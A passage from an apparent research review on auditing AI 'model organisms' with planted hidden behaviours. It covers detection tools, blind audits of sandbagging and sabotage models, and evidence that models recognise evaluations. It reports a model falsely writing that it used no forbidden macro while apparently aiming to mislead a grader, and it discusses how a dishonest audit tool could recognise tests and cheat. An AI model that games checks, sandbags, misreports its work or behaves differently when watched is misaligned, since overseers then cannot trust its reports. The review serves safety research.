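where $s_r$ is the tool's success rate on recipe $r$ and $w_r$ is that recipe's share of the organisms. Text completion with the helper shows how much the weights can matter. On AuditBench's document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after weaker training against confession and in 82.6% after KTO. Half of the organisms are document-trained and the overall rate is 58.0%, so the rate on transcript-trained models must be about 31%. A benchmark with documents alone would have given the same tool 85%.

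This tool has the model continue raw text, which suits document-trained organisms because they learned their behaviour from raw text. Nobody designed it to cheat, and a developer who had only such organisms to practise on could honestly expect it to work nearly everywhere. A sharp drop in performance from one recipe to another is therefore poor evidence that a tool was designed to cheat. Good results on every recipe in a benchmark don't prove that it wasn't, since a tool designed to cheat might recognise every recipe.

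User sampling, in which a tool has the organism write users' messages, shows the same problem. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The organism invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues think these invented users reflect the training data. A chatbot that had developed the same favouritism through ordinary training might not invent them.

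Organisms that differ only in the order of their training data add little evidence, because changing the order hardly affected the cake models' scores. Szablewski and colleagues advise benchmark developers to vary the training recipe as well as the quirk, and to match and report how often each organism shows its behaviour.

### Readable, recognisable and realistic

The studies so far measure how hard an organism is to interpret, not whether a tool can recognise it as a test. The activation oracle seldom identifies the quirk of a distilled student, but a tool does not need to identify a quirk to detect unusual fine-tuning of a small public model. Szablewski and colleagues have published their students, so a list of file hashes would identify them all. Nobody has reported training a classifier to separate distilled or integrated organisms from ordinary models of the same size, so their recognition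 rate is unknown. Planted flattery, by contrast, is easy to detect but hard to distinguish from an ordinary chatbot's flattery.

Being hard to audit does not make a model organism realistic. The argument for integrated training is that it resembles one way a quirk could enter a commercial model by accident, but nobody has compared the result with a model in which that happened. Real flaws may also be easier to find than those in the hardest organisms. For example, anyone could detect ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins by counting words. A benchmark made only of distilled students might therefore lead an evaluator to reject a tool that would have found many real problems.

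Kane and colleagues provide a little direct evidence about flaws that nobody is known to have planted. Their method fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small, random share of the trainable weights, on the theory that a model that already has the tendency will pick it up more easily. The method distinguished unmodified Qwen 3 14B from all seven of the AuditBench organisms that had passed their check. They then applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Training 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the false-claim score that training all of them produced. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in this model. The method worked on both planted and unplanted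 behaviours, but it requires the auditor to know what to look for, and the researchers did not establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

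## Attempts to make test models resemble ordinary ones

Installing a behaviour can damage a model in unrelated ways, and the damage may be easier to notice than the behaviour. For example, one of the released Pando organisms gives a yes-or-no answer about buying a car but outputs nothing when asked for its reasons. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checks for this kind of damage and ways to train organisms without causing it. The eleven earlier works it surveyed all reported how often an organism showed its behaviour, but none fully measured how well it could still hold a conversation.

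### Four criteria

Each criterion compares an organism with its base model, the ordinary model from which somebody fine-tuned it:

- *The behaviour is there.* The organism shows it often when the trigger is in the prompt, and seldom on similar prompts without the trigger.
- *Capabilities survive.* The organism does about as well as its base model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades its chat answers.
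- *Its reasoning text looks ordinary.* Both models solve the same school mathematics problems step by step. A judge (another language model) sees a few labelled solutions from each and then has to tell which of the two wrote a new one. An accuracy of 50% is ideal, because it means that the judge is guessing.
- *Its activations do not reveal the plant.* Ideally, none of the tokens that the Activation Difference Lens returns has anything to do with the behaviour.

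Wang and colleagues convert most results into scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means indistinguishable from the base model. For capabilities, the score is the organism's result divided by the base model's. If $d$ is the judge's accuracy and $e$ is the share of tokens related to the behaviour, the other two scores are

$$\text{score}_{\text{text}} = \min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big), \qquad \text{score}_{\text{act}} = 1-e.$$

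The released Pando organisms have an average text score of 0.467, so the judge's accuracy was $1 - 0.467/2$, or about 76.7%. The total variation distance between an organism's solutions and its base model's is therefore at least 0.53, by the $2a-1$ rule.

That distance applies to single solutions, but a tool can collect many. If the judge's errors were independent, a majority vote over 11 solutions from the same model would be right about 97.5% of the time, and even a judge with 55% accuracy would reach 99.9% with 1,001 solutions. A text score close to 1 therefore offers little protection against a tool that can request a thousand solutions, though it offers some against a tool that collects only a few.

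### Retraining the Pando organisms

Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 Pando organisms that use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car and were not trained to explain their decisions. Pando's creators had trained them with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Wang and colleagues trained a new version of each organism from the same base model, Gemma 2 2B, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. Each new version had to follow its rule in at least 95% of new cases, the same standard Pando's creators had used.

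| Version | Judge's accuracy on reasoning text | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% (by definition) | 7.5 |
| Released organisms | 76–78% | 5.9–6.7 |
| Retrained with DPO | 53–58% | 6.9–7.1 |
| Released, with chat data mixed in | 97–99% | 5.8–6.0 |
| Released, with web text mixed in | 96–98% | 4.6–4.7 |

The ranges cover rules of different complexity. In the second and third rows, each end of a range is an average over 20 organisms. The last two rows are each based on only three organisms.

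Retraining removed most of the damage to chat quality and made the reasoning text much harder to recognise. The activations had shown little trace of the planted rule even before retraining. In the released organisms, only 1.4% of the lens's tokens related to the rule, although each organism had learned from 100,000 examples about cars. This makes sense if the traces in other organisms come from overfitting, because the Pando organisms learned only to output "yes" or "no", and a constant bias towards cars would not help to predict either word. An evaluator who checked only the activations would have approved organisms that a judge can recognise from a single mathematics solution about three times in four.

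### Biased medical models

Wang and colleagues also built their own organisms to represent a fault that a medical model could plausibly pick up from its training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: aggressive treatment for young patients, low doses for Asian patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. The training data for each bias consisted of 1,500 questions about patients in the group that triggered it and 500 about patients in other groups. They trained the model only on which option to choose, so that any reasoning it wrote afterwards would come from the base model's existing behaviour.

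All recipes and settings together produced 603 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), of which 163 showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it to be kept. For the age bias, a checkpoint had to choose the aggressive option for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of others. Unmodified Llama chose it for about 30% of young patients and about 23% of others.

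DPO preserved the model's medical knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning did. On general medical questions, supervised fine-tuning checkpoints kept on average 74% to 89% of the base model's accuracy, depending on the bias, while DPO checkpoints kept 88% to 99%. The reason is unclear. DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, but when the researchers added a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning, medical accuracy hardly changed.

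Plain DPO was not enough to install these biases. For the age bias, models trained this way gave the biased answer in only 17% of cases on average, and 43% of the responses contained no readable answer. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the "DPO" organisms with a mixture of DPO and supervised fine-tuning, adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. This raised the average to 63%.

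The next table converts their average text scores back into the judge's accuracy.

| Recipe | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53% | 54% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with chat data | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| DPO | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| DPO with chat data | 56% | 56% | 53% |
| DPO, merged toward the base model | 52% | 51% | 52% |

### Merging toward the base model

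The recipe in the last row starts from a finished DPO organism and moves its weights part of the way back. If $W_0$ are the base model's weights and $W_{\text{tgt}}$ the organism's, the merged model has the weights

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tgt}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

At $q = 0.8$, a weight that training had raised from 2.0 to 3.0 becomes 2.8. For a LoRA organism, merging multiplies the adapter's addition to the frozen base weights by $q$.

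Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from a method for aligning language models under constraints. The aim is to make the behaviour as strong as possible while keeping every other criterion above a chosen minimum. The base model lacks the behaviour but meets all the other criteria by construction, while the finished organism has the behaviour but may fail the other criteria. A model between the two might meet them all.

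This worked well on one organism with the age bias. Before merging, the organism chose the aggressive option for 72% of young patients. The rate was still about 75% at $q = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, and it fell below the required 60% only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. The test has 50 questions of this kind, so a difference of three percentage points is one or two answers. As $q$ decreased, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the base model's, and the judge's accuracy fell from about 54.5% to 50%.

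The average benefit was much smaller. For each bias, the merged checkpoints had the highest combined score of any recipe, but they led plain DPO by only 0.003 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, merging noticeably lowers the judge's accuracy only for the race bias. Merging also often weakened the behaviour too much. Only 58 of 315 merged checkpoints met the standard for the behaviour, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged ones.

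Merging does little to hide a test model from a tool that has the reference weights. Multiplying the difference between the two sets of weights by 0.8 changes neither its rank nor its directions, so a check for LoRA's low rank would give the same result. The Activation Difference Lens might still work almost as well, because it searches for the scale at which a difference is easiest to read and would compensate if merging mainly made the difference smaller.

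### Three findings about unrelated data

If narrow training data cause the traces, mixing in unrelated text is an obvious remedy. Three studies have tried this, and their results seem to conflict.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports the most favourable result. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into the 40,000 training documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 web texts, one for every ten documents, was enough to reduce the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no auditing agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the planted belief weakened along with the trace. The other two models lost less of the belief, although in Qwen3 1.7B some relevant tokens remained at every ratio. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted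 behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data had no dependable effect on how easily the activation oracle found the quirk. Among eight pairs of OLMo organisms, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two and substantially easier in two, and it made little difference in four. In distilled students, mixing lowered the oracle's success rate by 17 percentage points when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 10 when the teacher had learned from documents.

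In Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, mixing in chat data made the reasoning text easier to recognise. The judge recognised it more often in all six comparisons, by 1 to 8 percentage points, and the activations had almost no trace to remove. The organisms had picked up the style of the added data. One chat collection contained many formatted answers, and organisms trained with it used bullet points in 11.1% of their solutions, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Another collection was terser, and its organisms wrote about half as many lines as the base model. Training on the chat data alone made the text about as recognisable as the mixture did.

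These findings are easier to reconcile because the studies held different things constant. Minder and colleagues added web text without retuning the training, so part of the drop in the trace may reflect a weaker belief, most clearly in Llama. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted each organism until it showed its quirk about as often as the others, which removes the advantage a weaker quirk would give.

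Mixing web text into the training data may also remove weak traces more easily than strong ones. When Wang and colleagues applied the Activation Difference Lens to organisms from the Lottery suite, 22.5% of the tokens were relevant for cake models trained on documents alone and 25.2% for those trained with web text as well. For Italian food models trained on documents, mixing reduced the figure from 4.6% to 0.3%. The strength of the trace cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Minder and colleagues did remove strong traces from models with false facts, including one about cakes.

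The third difference is in what the studies measured. Mixing in unrelated data can shrink the trace of the subject while adding a trace of the data's own style, and only the comparison of reasoning texts would detect the second. The three Pando organisms with web text were nearly as recognisable as those with chat data, so chat data are not the only cause. Any added text that the base model would not have written may change the organism's style. Mixing in answers that the base model wrote might avoid this, but that would need testing.

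### Closer to the base model, yet easier to read

Studies also conflict on how readable realistic organisms are. Szablewski and colleagues found that organisms made by integrated training or distillation were usually harder to interpret than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 OLMo organisms from the same suite, none of them distilled, and found that those closest to the base model were the easiest to read with the logit lens. The lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with the naturalness of the reasoning text, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

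Whether a tool uses a reference model explains much of the conflict. The finding about integrated organisms came from tools that compare an organism with its ancestor. The correlations above came from applying the logit lens to the organism's activations alone. When the lens was applied to activation differences instead, the correlations with general knowledge and chat quality were close to zero (0.16 and 0.01).

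The order of the two submarine models reversed when the lens was used without the ancestor for comparison. With the ancestor, the lens found far more in the last layer of the model trained on transcripts alone than in that of the integrated model. Without it, the integrated model was easier to read, but the lens gave submarine-related words a probability of only 0.087%, against 0.016% for the other model. An auditor who did not already know the quirk could easily overlook such a weak signal.

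The training method accounts for most of the correlation. Organisms trained on preferences did better on general knowledge, chat quality and the logit lens than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. After adjusting for the quirk, a randomly chosen organism trained on preferences would have a higher logit lens score than a randomly chosen one trained by supervised fine-tuning 96% of the time.

The Pando organisms give better evidence, because each exists in two versions with the same rule. The more retraining improved an organism's knowledge and chat quality, the more it tended to improve the logit lens's results. One organism's rule depended mainly on the make of the car, and it usually rejected BMWs. Across six such rejections, "BMW" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterwards. Before retraining, an agent that read the tokens usually inferred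 a rule based on price alone. Afterwards, it usually included the make as well, and its typical accuracy rose from 56% to about 76%. Of the nine tools and baselines that Wang and colleagues tried, only circuit tracing showed another significant link with the criteria, and that link was less robust.

For the medical organisms, even the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more of the race bias in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). It revealed less of the gender bias (−0.40) and the age bias (−0.49) in organisms with better chat quality.

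The audit results also depended heavily on the kind of bias. Wang and colleagues had an agent audit all 163 checkpoints three times each, and it found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. When organisms gave a biased answer, their reasoning openly used the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% and age 9%. An agent that could read this text often needed no interpretability tool. On the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's average grade. In one run, lithium, a drug that was not in the question, appeared in the steered model's output, and the agent used its whole budget investigating a suspected lithium bias without testing the patient's age.

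### Degraded organisms

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment in June 2026, looked for similar damage in other public collections, including AuditBench. Most organisms kept nearly all of their general knowledge, but they followed instructions less well than their base models, and their preferences between outcomes became much less consistent. No organism stayed close to its base model on every measure.

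The most useful finding for recognising tests is that AuditBench organisms trained on documents about PRISM-4, the fictitious assistant from Nexus Research, sometimes mention it even without the system prompt that introduces it. When the note's team ran the 14-billion-parameter versions without that prompt, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. One organism, given only the words "Imagine a world" to continue, began to criticise AI systems like PRISM-4 for explaining their internal logic poorly. If responses were independent, searching 20 of them for either name would identify such an organism about 96% of the time. The search would almost never mistake an ordinary model for one.

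Some of these leaks also reveal the planted behaviour. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% came from prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those also stated the organism's planted behaviour as a documented fact, which is roughly 3% of all responses. In a comment on the note, a group of independent researchers described a tool that exploits such leaks. It has the organism complete many text openings and ranks the results by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a reference model. The group says that an auditor with this tool detected the behaviour in 73% of cases on AuditBench, and in nearly all cases for document-trained models. It warns that future deceptive models would not leak in this way.

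Some of the damage has more ordinary explanations. One organism used its thinking format correctly in only 56% of answers, compared with 100% for the base model, and sometimes began its reasoning with junk words. One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had deliberately trained these Qwen models without reasoning, because a model that thinks aloud is harder to keep from revealing its secret. Sheshadri and colleagues consider resistance to confessing necessary for realism, since a model that confesses freely does not behave like one that is concealing something. The attempt to make the organisms conceal their secrets realistically therefore probably made their reasoning less realistic. The creator added that the main AuditBench results come from the Llama models.

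Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, because playing a humorous or flattering character naturally makes a model worse at following precise instructions, and a model tuned for chat may predict web text less well without being damaged. The commenter concluded that the organisms' quirks were more conspicuous than they should be for testing audits, which is a narrower but still serious complaint.

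### Brittle organisms

Planted behaviours can also be easy to erase. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so. At first it obeyed about 81% of them. After further fine-tuning on 500 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to this behaviour, it obeyed about 8%. A false fact planted in another model lasted better under the same kind of training, but the share of answers reflecting it still fell from 77% to 29%.

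Fine-tuning a test model can remove its planted behaviour, which can make a failed audit look successful. Fine-tuning one model for honesty raised its rate of confession from less than 1% to 59%, but it then obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so it was mostly confessing to something it no longer did. Evaluators therefore cannot safely use such models to test tools that fine-tune the target unless they check that the behaviour survives.

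A dishonest tool with access to the weights might use the same weakness to recognise tests. It could fine-tune a copy of the model for a few minutes and check whether a suspicious behaviour disappears. This would work only if behaviours from ordinary training last longer, which the experiments did not test.

### The limits of resembling a base model

Wang and colleagues describe the link between their criteria and audit results as a correlation, and the Pando data show how misleading such a link can be. In a further analysis of the released Pando organisms, the most capable ones were easier to audit with nearly every tool. But this was just as true for an agent that saw only ten of an organism's decisions and never used the organism itself, so the organism's general knowledge could not have helped it. Some rules were simpler than others, which made them easier to guess and meant they did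 less harm to the model when installed. Once the analysis accounted for this, no significant correlation between capability and audit success remained. Comparing two versions with the same rule avoids this problem, but retraining changes many things about a model at once, and any of them might have affected the logit lens.

An organism builder can also easily meet the criteria without making the organism resemble an ordinary model. If the builder added a few thousand of the base model's own mathematics solutions to the training data, the judge might do no better than chance, even though every other kind of answer remained as odd as before. A dishonest tool builder could still exploit the oddness in those other answers. Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment both warn against training organisms to score well on the measures they propose.

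The most serious limit is that the base model is used as the standard. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes two kinds of realism: whether a model behaves like one that a company might deploy, and whether its fault could have arisen in a plausible training process. Closeness to the base model is evidence only of the first, and imperfect evidence. A hospital that fine-tuned Llama on its own records would probably get a model whose reasoning text a judge could easily tell from Llama's, and whose activations lean towards medicine. That model would fail two of the four criteria despite being a real product. A test model that passed all four would be a public model with a very small change. If real targets usually differ more from their base models, a tool with a library of public models could recognise the test model by how little it had changed.

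## Blind audits, audits of production models and recorded cases of test recognition

There is no recorded case of an audit tool detecting test models. The closest evidence from practice comes from blind audits, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what was planted in it, and from products that detected a test and behaved differently. Evaluators also lack confirmed examples of real flaws, and audits of commercial models could supply some.

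### The auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known blind audit of a language model. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model grades answers during training and can have unintended biases.

The researchers first trained the target on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. These included harmless biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and harmful ones, such as scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The target also showed biased behaviour that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned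 a general objective in addition to the 47 trained behaviours.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three could inspect its weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only query it. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. This is consistent with the idea that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence.

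The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had installed it, but they knew the researchers had planted something, so a team that found nothing after a day knew to keep looking. An auditor of a commercial model does not know whether there is anything to find. The game also lacked a model with nothing planted in it, so it could not measure false alarms.

Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game because they already know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents played it instead. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and the rate rose to 42% when another process combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic acknowledges that it had also used the game to develop the agents, which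 may have inflated the results.

The success of sparse autoencoders in this game depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, cite an earlier finding that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's own data but failed with one trained on data without the Oxford documents. They worry that the first kind of autoencoder may work mainly as an elaborate search for incriminating training data. A flaw that arises by accident usually has no training documents that describe it.

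Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the target. One turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat h(z)$. Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2,$$

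so the text has to preserve whatever matters most about the activation. Agents with this tool found the hidden objective without access to the training data, even though the tool's own training text did not include the Oxford documents. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text did not reliably help.

The experiment also shows how easily knowledge of a public test can get into an evaluation. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original paper. They also revised the grading rules after deciding that the old ones gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. The revision may well have been fair, but it left the tool's builders in control of how the tool was graded.

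### The public replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation. They then trained the model against an automated interrogator until it almost never confessed.

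Two techniques that had worked on the original model failed on the replica. Asking the original to write the user's messages had revealed information about reward model biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person had done so in 11.4%. On the replica, both rates were close to zero. Both models had the same objective, so whether a technique worked again depended on the organism. The replica differed from the original in both base model and training recipe, and either could be responsible.

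A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model was more promising. One of its features activated when the replica exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or adding unnecessary decimal places, but it also activated on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not run an auditing game on the replica, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

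### Blind audits that include innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which a red team prepared five models. Two of them deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, on some capability tests. The other three did not, but two of those had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, so evidence of fine-tuning was not enough to identify a sandbagger.

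To guard against test recognition, the rules of the game barred the auditors, called the blue team, from working out which public model each target came from. The blue team also could not use comparisons between the five targets as evidence, because models from the same red team might share artificial similarities. Although people can agree to ignore such clues, an evaluator has no way to make an untrusted tool ignore them.

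After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one model in five correctly. It gave each of the non-sandbagging models a probability above 90% of being a sandbagger, and the only model it was willing to deploy was a sandbagger. One of the non-sandbagging models was functionally the same as the small public model the team had been using as a trusted reference, but the team still put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%.

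In a second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models, and it got two of the five right. Probes had correctly identified one sandbagger in the first phase, but they also reacted to the harmless habits, and the team did not consider them reliable.

Anthropic had more success with an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to evade an audit, and added two benign versions. The auditor was a researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real pre-release audits. He identified all five models correctly within two hours, with help from an automated agent.

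| Blind audit | Planted models | Innocent models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing game | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 teams found the objective |
| Sandbagging game, without fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging game, with fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Overt saboteurs | 3 | 2 | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |

On its own, the automated agent found only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced transcripts that incriminated the other two, but it left this evidence out of its overall summaries, and the evidence was obscured in its average scores by many signs of milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

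The benign versions misbehaved noticeably more than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the benign models had behaved as well as the product, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. By the same reasoning, a tool given the product's usual scores could probably have told all five test models from the product, including the two with nothing planted in them. Few evaluators can start from a model closer to a commercial one than Anthropic did here.

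### Findings from audits before release

Companies have begun to use interpretability tools on models they are about to release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) calls one such examination an initial effort and recommends making the practice a standard part of safety evaluation. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add three cases from the audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some better supported by other evidence than others.

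In the best-supported case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. In one conversation, this output referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they found matching examples when they searched the training data.

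The training data are a separate record from the model's activations, so this is real confirmation, but it is limited. The same company built the model and the tool and checked the result, and the fault was visible before anyone used the tool. A deceptive tool could explain visible faults correctly and misreport only the hidden ones.

The second case has weaker support. Given a calculator rigged to return 492, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that answer. Attribution graphs supported this explanation, but they are another interpretability method applied to the same model and could share some of the autoencoder's errors.

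In the third case, Mythos Preview used a macro (a stored set of commands) after being told not to, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. According to the autoencoder, the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader. Anyone can check that the line was false, but the evidence for the intention behind it comes from the autoencoder. The researchers tested the autoencoder's account of a similar situation by intervening on activations, but in a toy setting with Opus 4.6.

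Such checks are necessary because the tool's texts often contain false details about the input, such as a book title that never appeared, although the general theme is usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes and repeated claims more than single details. The tool also starts as a copy of the model, which is a further reason for caution if the model itself is under suspicion. The researchers suggest that training for accurate reconstruction may make the tool report honestly even if the model would not. They also found little sign of hidden messages in the texts, since paraphrasing or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction.

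*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that many of the evaluators in the assessment of that later release come from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Confirmation from training data, as in the language case, is less exposed to this problem.

### Why reliable natural labels are scarce

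Only confirmed findings of this kind let researchers check an audit method against known flaws that nobody planted. There may be hardly any such findings for the most worrying flaws. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a deception detector properly requires examples confidently known to be deceptive or honest, and that researchers lack them.

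The researchers are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system acts to give somebody a false belief. A false statement alone does not establish this. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably following a learned reflex, and a model that lies while playing a secret agent may be writing fiction. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro such a role, it described its own posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue, which suggests it treated the prompt as a creative writing exercise.

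A model's beliefs can also be unclear. The researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself, in which case its false answers were honest.

Smith and colleagues came to think that fine-tuning mostly does not solve the problem, though they had hoped an experimenter could plant a belief and then train the model to contradict it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does, but it may add only a reflex rather than a belief. Training on synthetic documents aims to change beliefs, but the experimenter then has to check whether the belief took hold, using the same uncertain methods as for any other model. Concealment makes this harder, because a model that never reveals the belief provides little evidence of having it.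 They see some promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice.

Natural cases have no planted structure, but they have more possible explanations. For example, the false line in Mythos Preview's script might reflect a plan to deceive, as the autoencoder results suggested, or a habit that training happened to reward. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically at all in natural settings.

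This argument applies less to flaws that can be defined by what a model does. Evaluators can establish that a model answered in the wrong language without knowing its intentions, and they can label flattery or false claims about completed work in much the same way. They could collect natural test cases of such flaws, and a tool's performance on them would be useful evidence. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently verify that it does.

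### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The clearest recorded case of a product built to detect its tests comes from the car industry. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation over software in about 482,000 diesel cars. The software detected official emissions tests and kept the full emission controls on only during them. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

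Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring cars' exhaust on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a diesel car from another manufacturer generally stayed within it. The discrepancy did not prove intent. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions and began a recall. It admitted what the software was for only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 models without an adequate explanation.

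From September 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test.

Volkswagen's case shows that a company with enough to gain will build a product that recognises tests, and that such a product can pass them for years. An audit tool that did the same would be harder to catch. The researchers could measure exhaust gas on any road, so they could compare the cars' performance inside and outside the laboratory. An evaluator can't measure a tool's accuracy on a real target this way, because the correct report is unknown.

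### Language models that recognise evaluations

Language models also recognise tests without being programmed to. The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its answer that it may be in a test. This misses any recognition that the model does not express, so researchers have started to look for it in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to turn Opus 4.6's activations into text during 16 evaluations. They sampled 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 texts referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions from real use inside the company, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

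When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, the measured awareness fell, as expected, or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried. However, a figure of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and sampling 50 points can miss a brief thought. On an evaluation that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, the model mentioned the test more often than the autoencoder detected awareness of it.

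*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives newer figures. Analysis of the activations indicated that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural evaluation. The notes also give a breakdown by turn:

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
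| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The text mentioned awareness in only about one in 23 of the turns where the activations clearly indicated it, so an evaluator who relied on the text would have missed nearly all of these cases.

Later models seem no less aware of being tested. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did. An automated audit gave the opposite result, which Anthropic apparently considers mistaken. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that rates of test awareness are significant and that the model does not always verbalise this awareness. These measurements use different prompts and methods, so they do not establish a trend.

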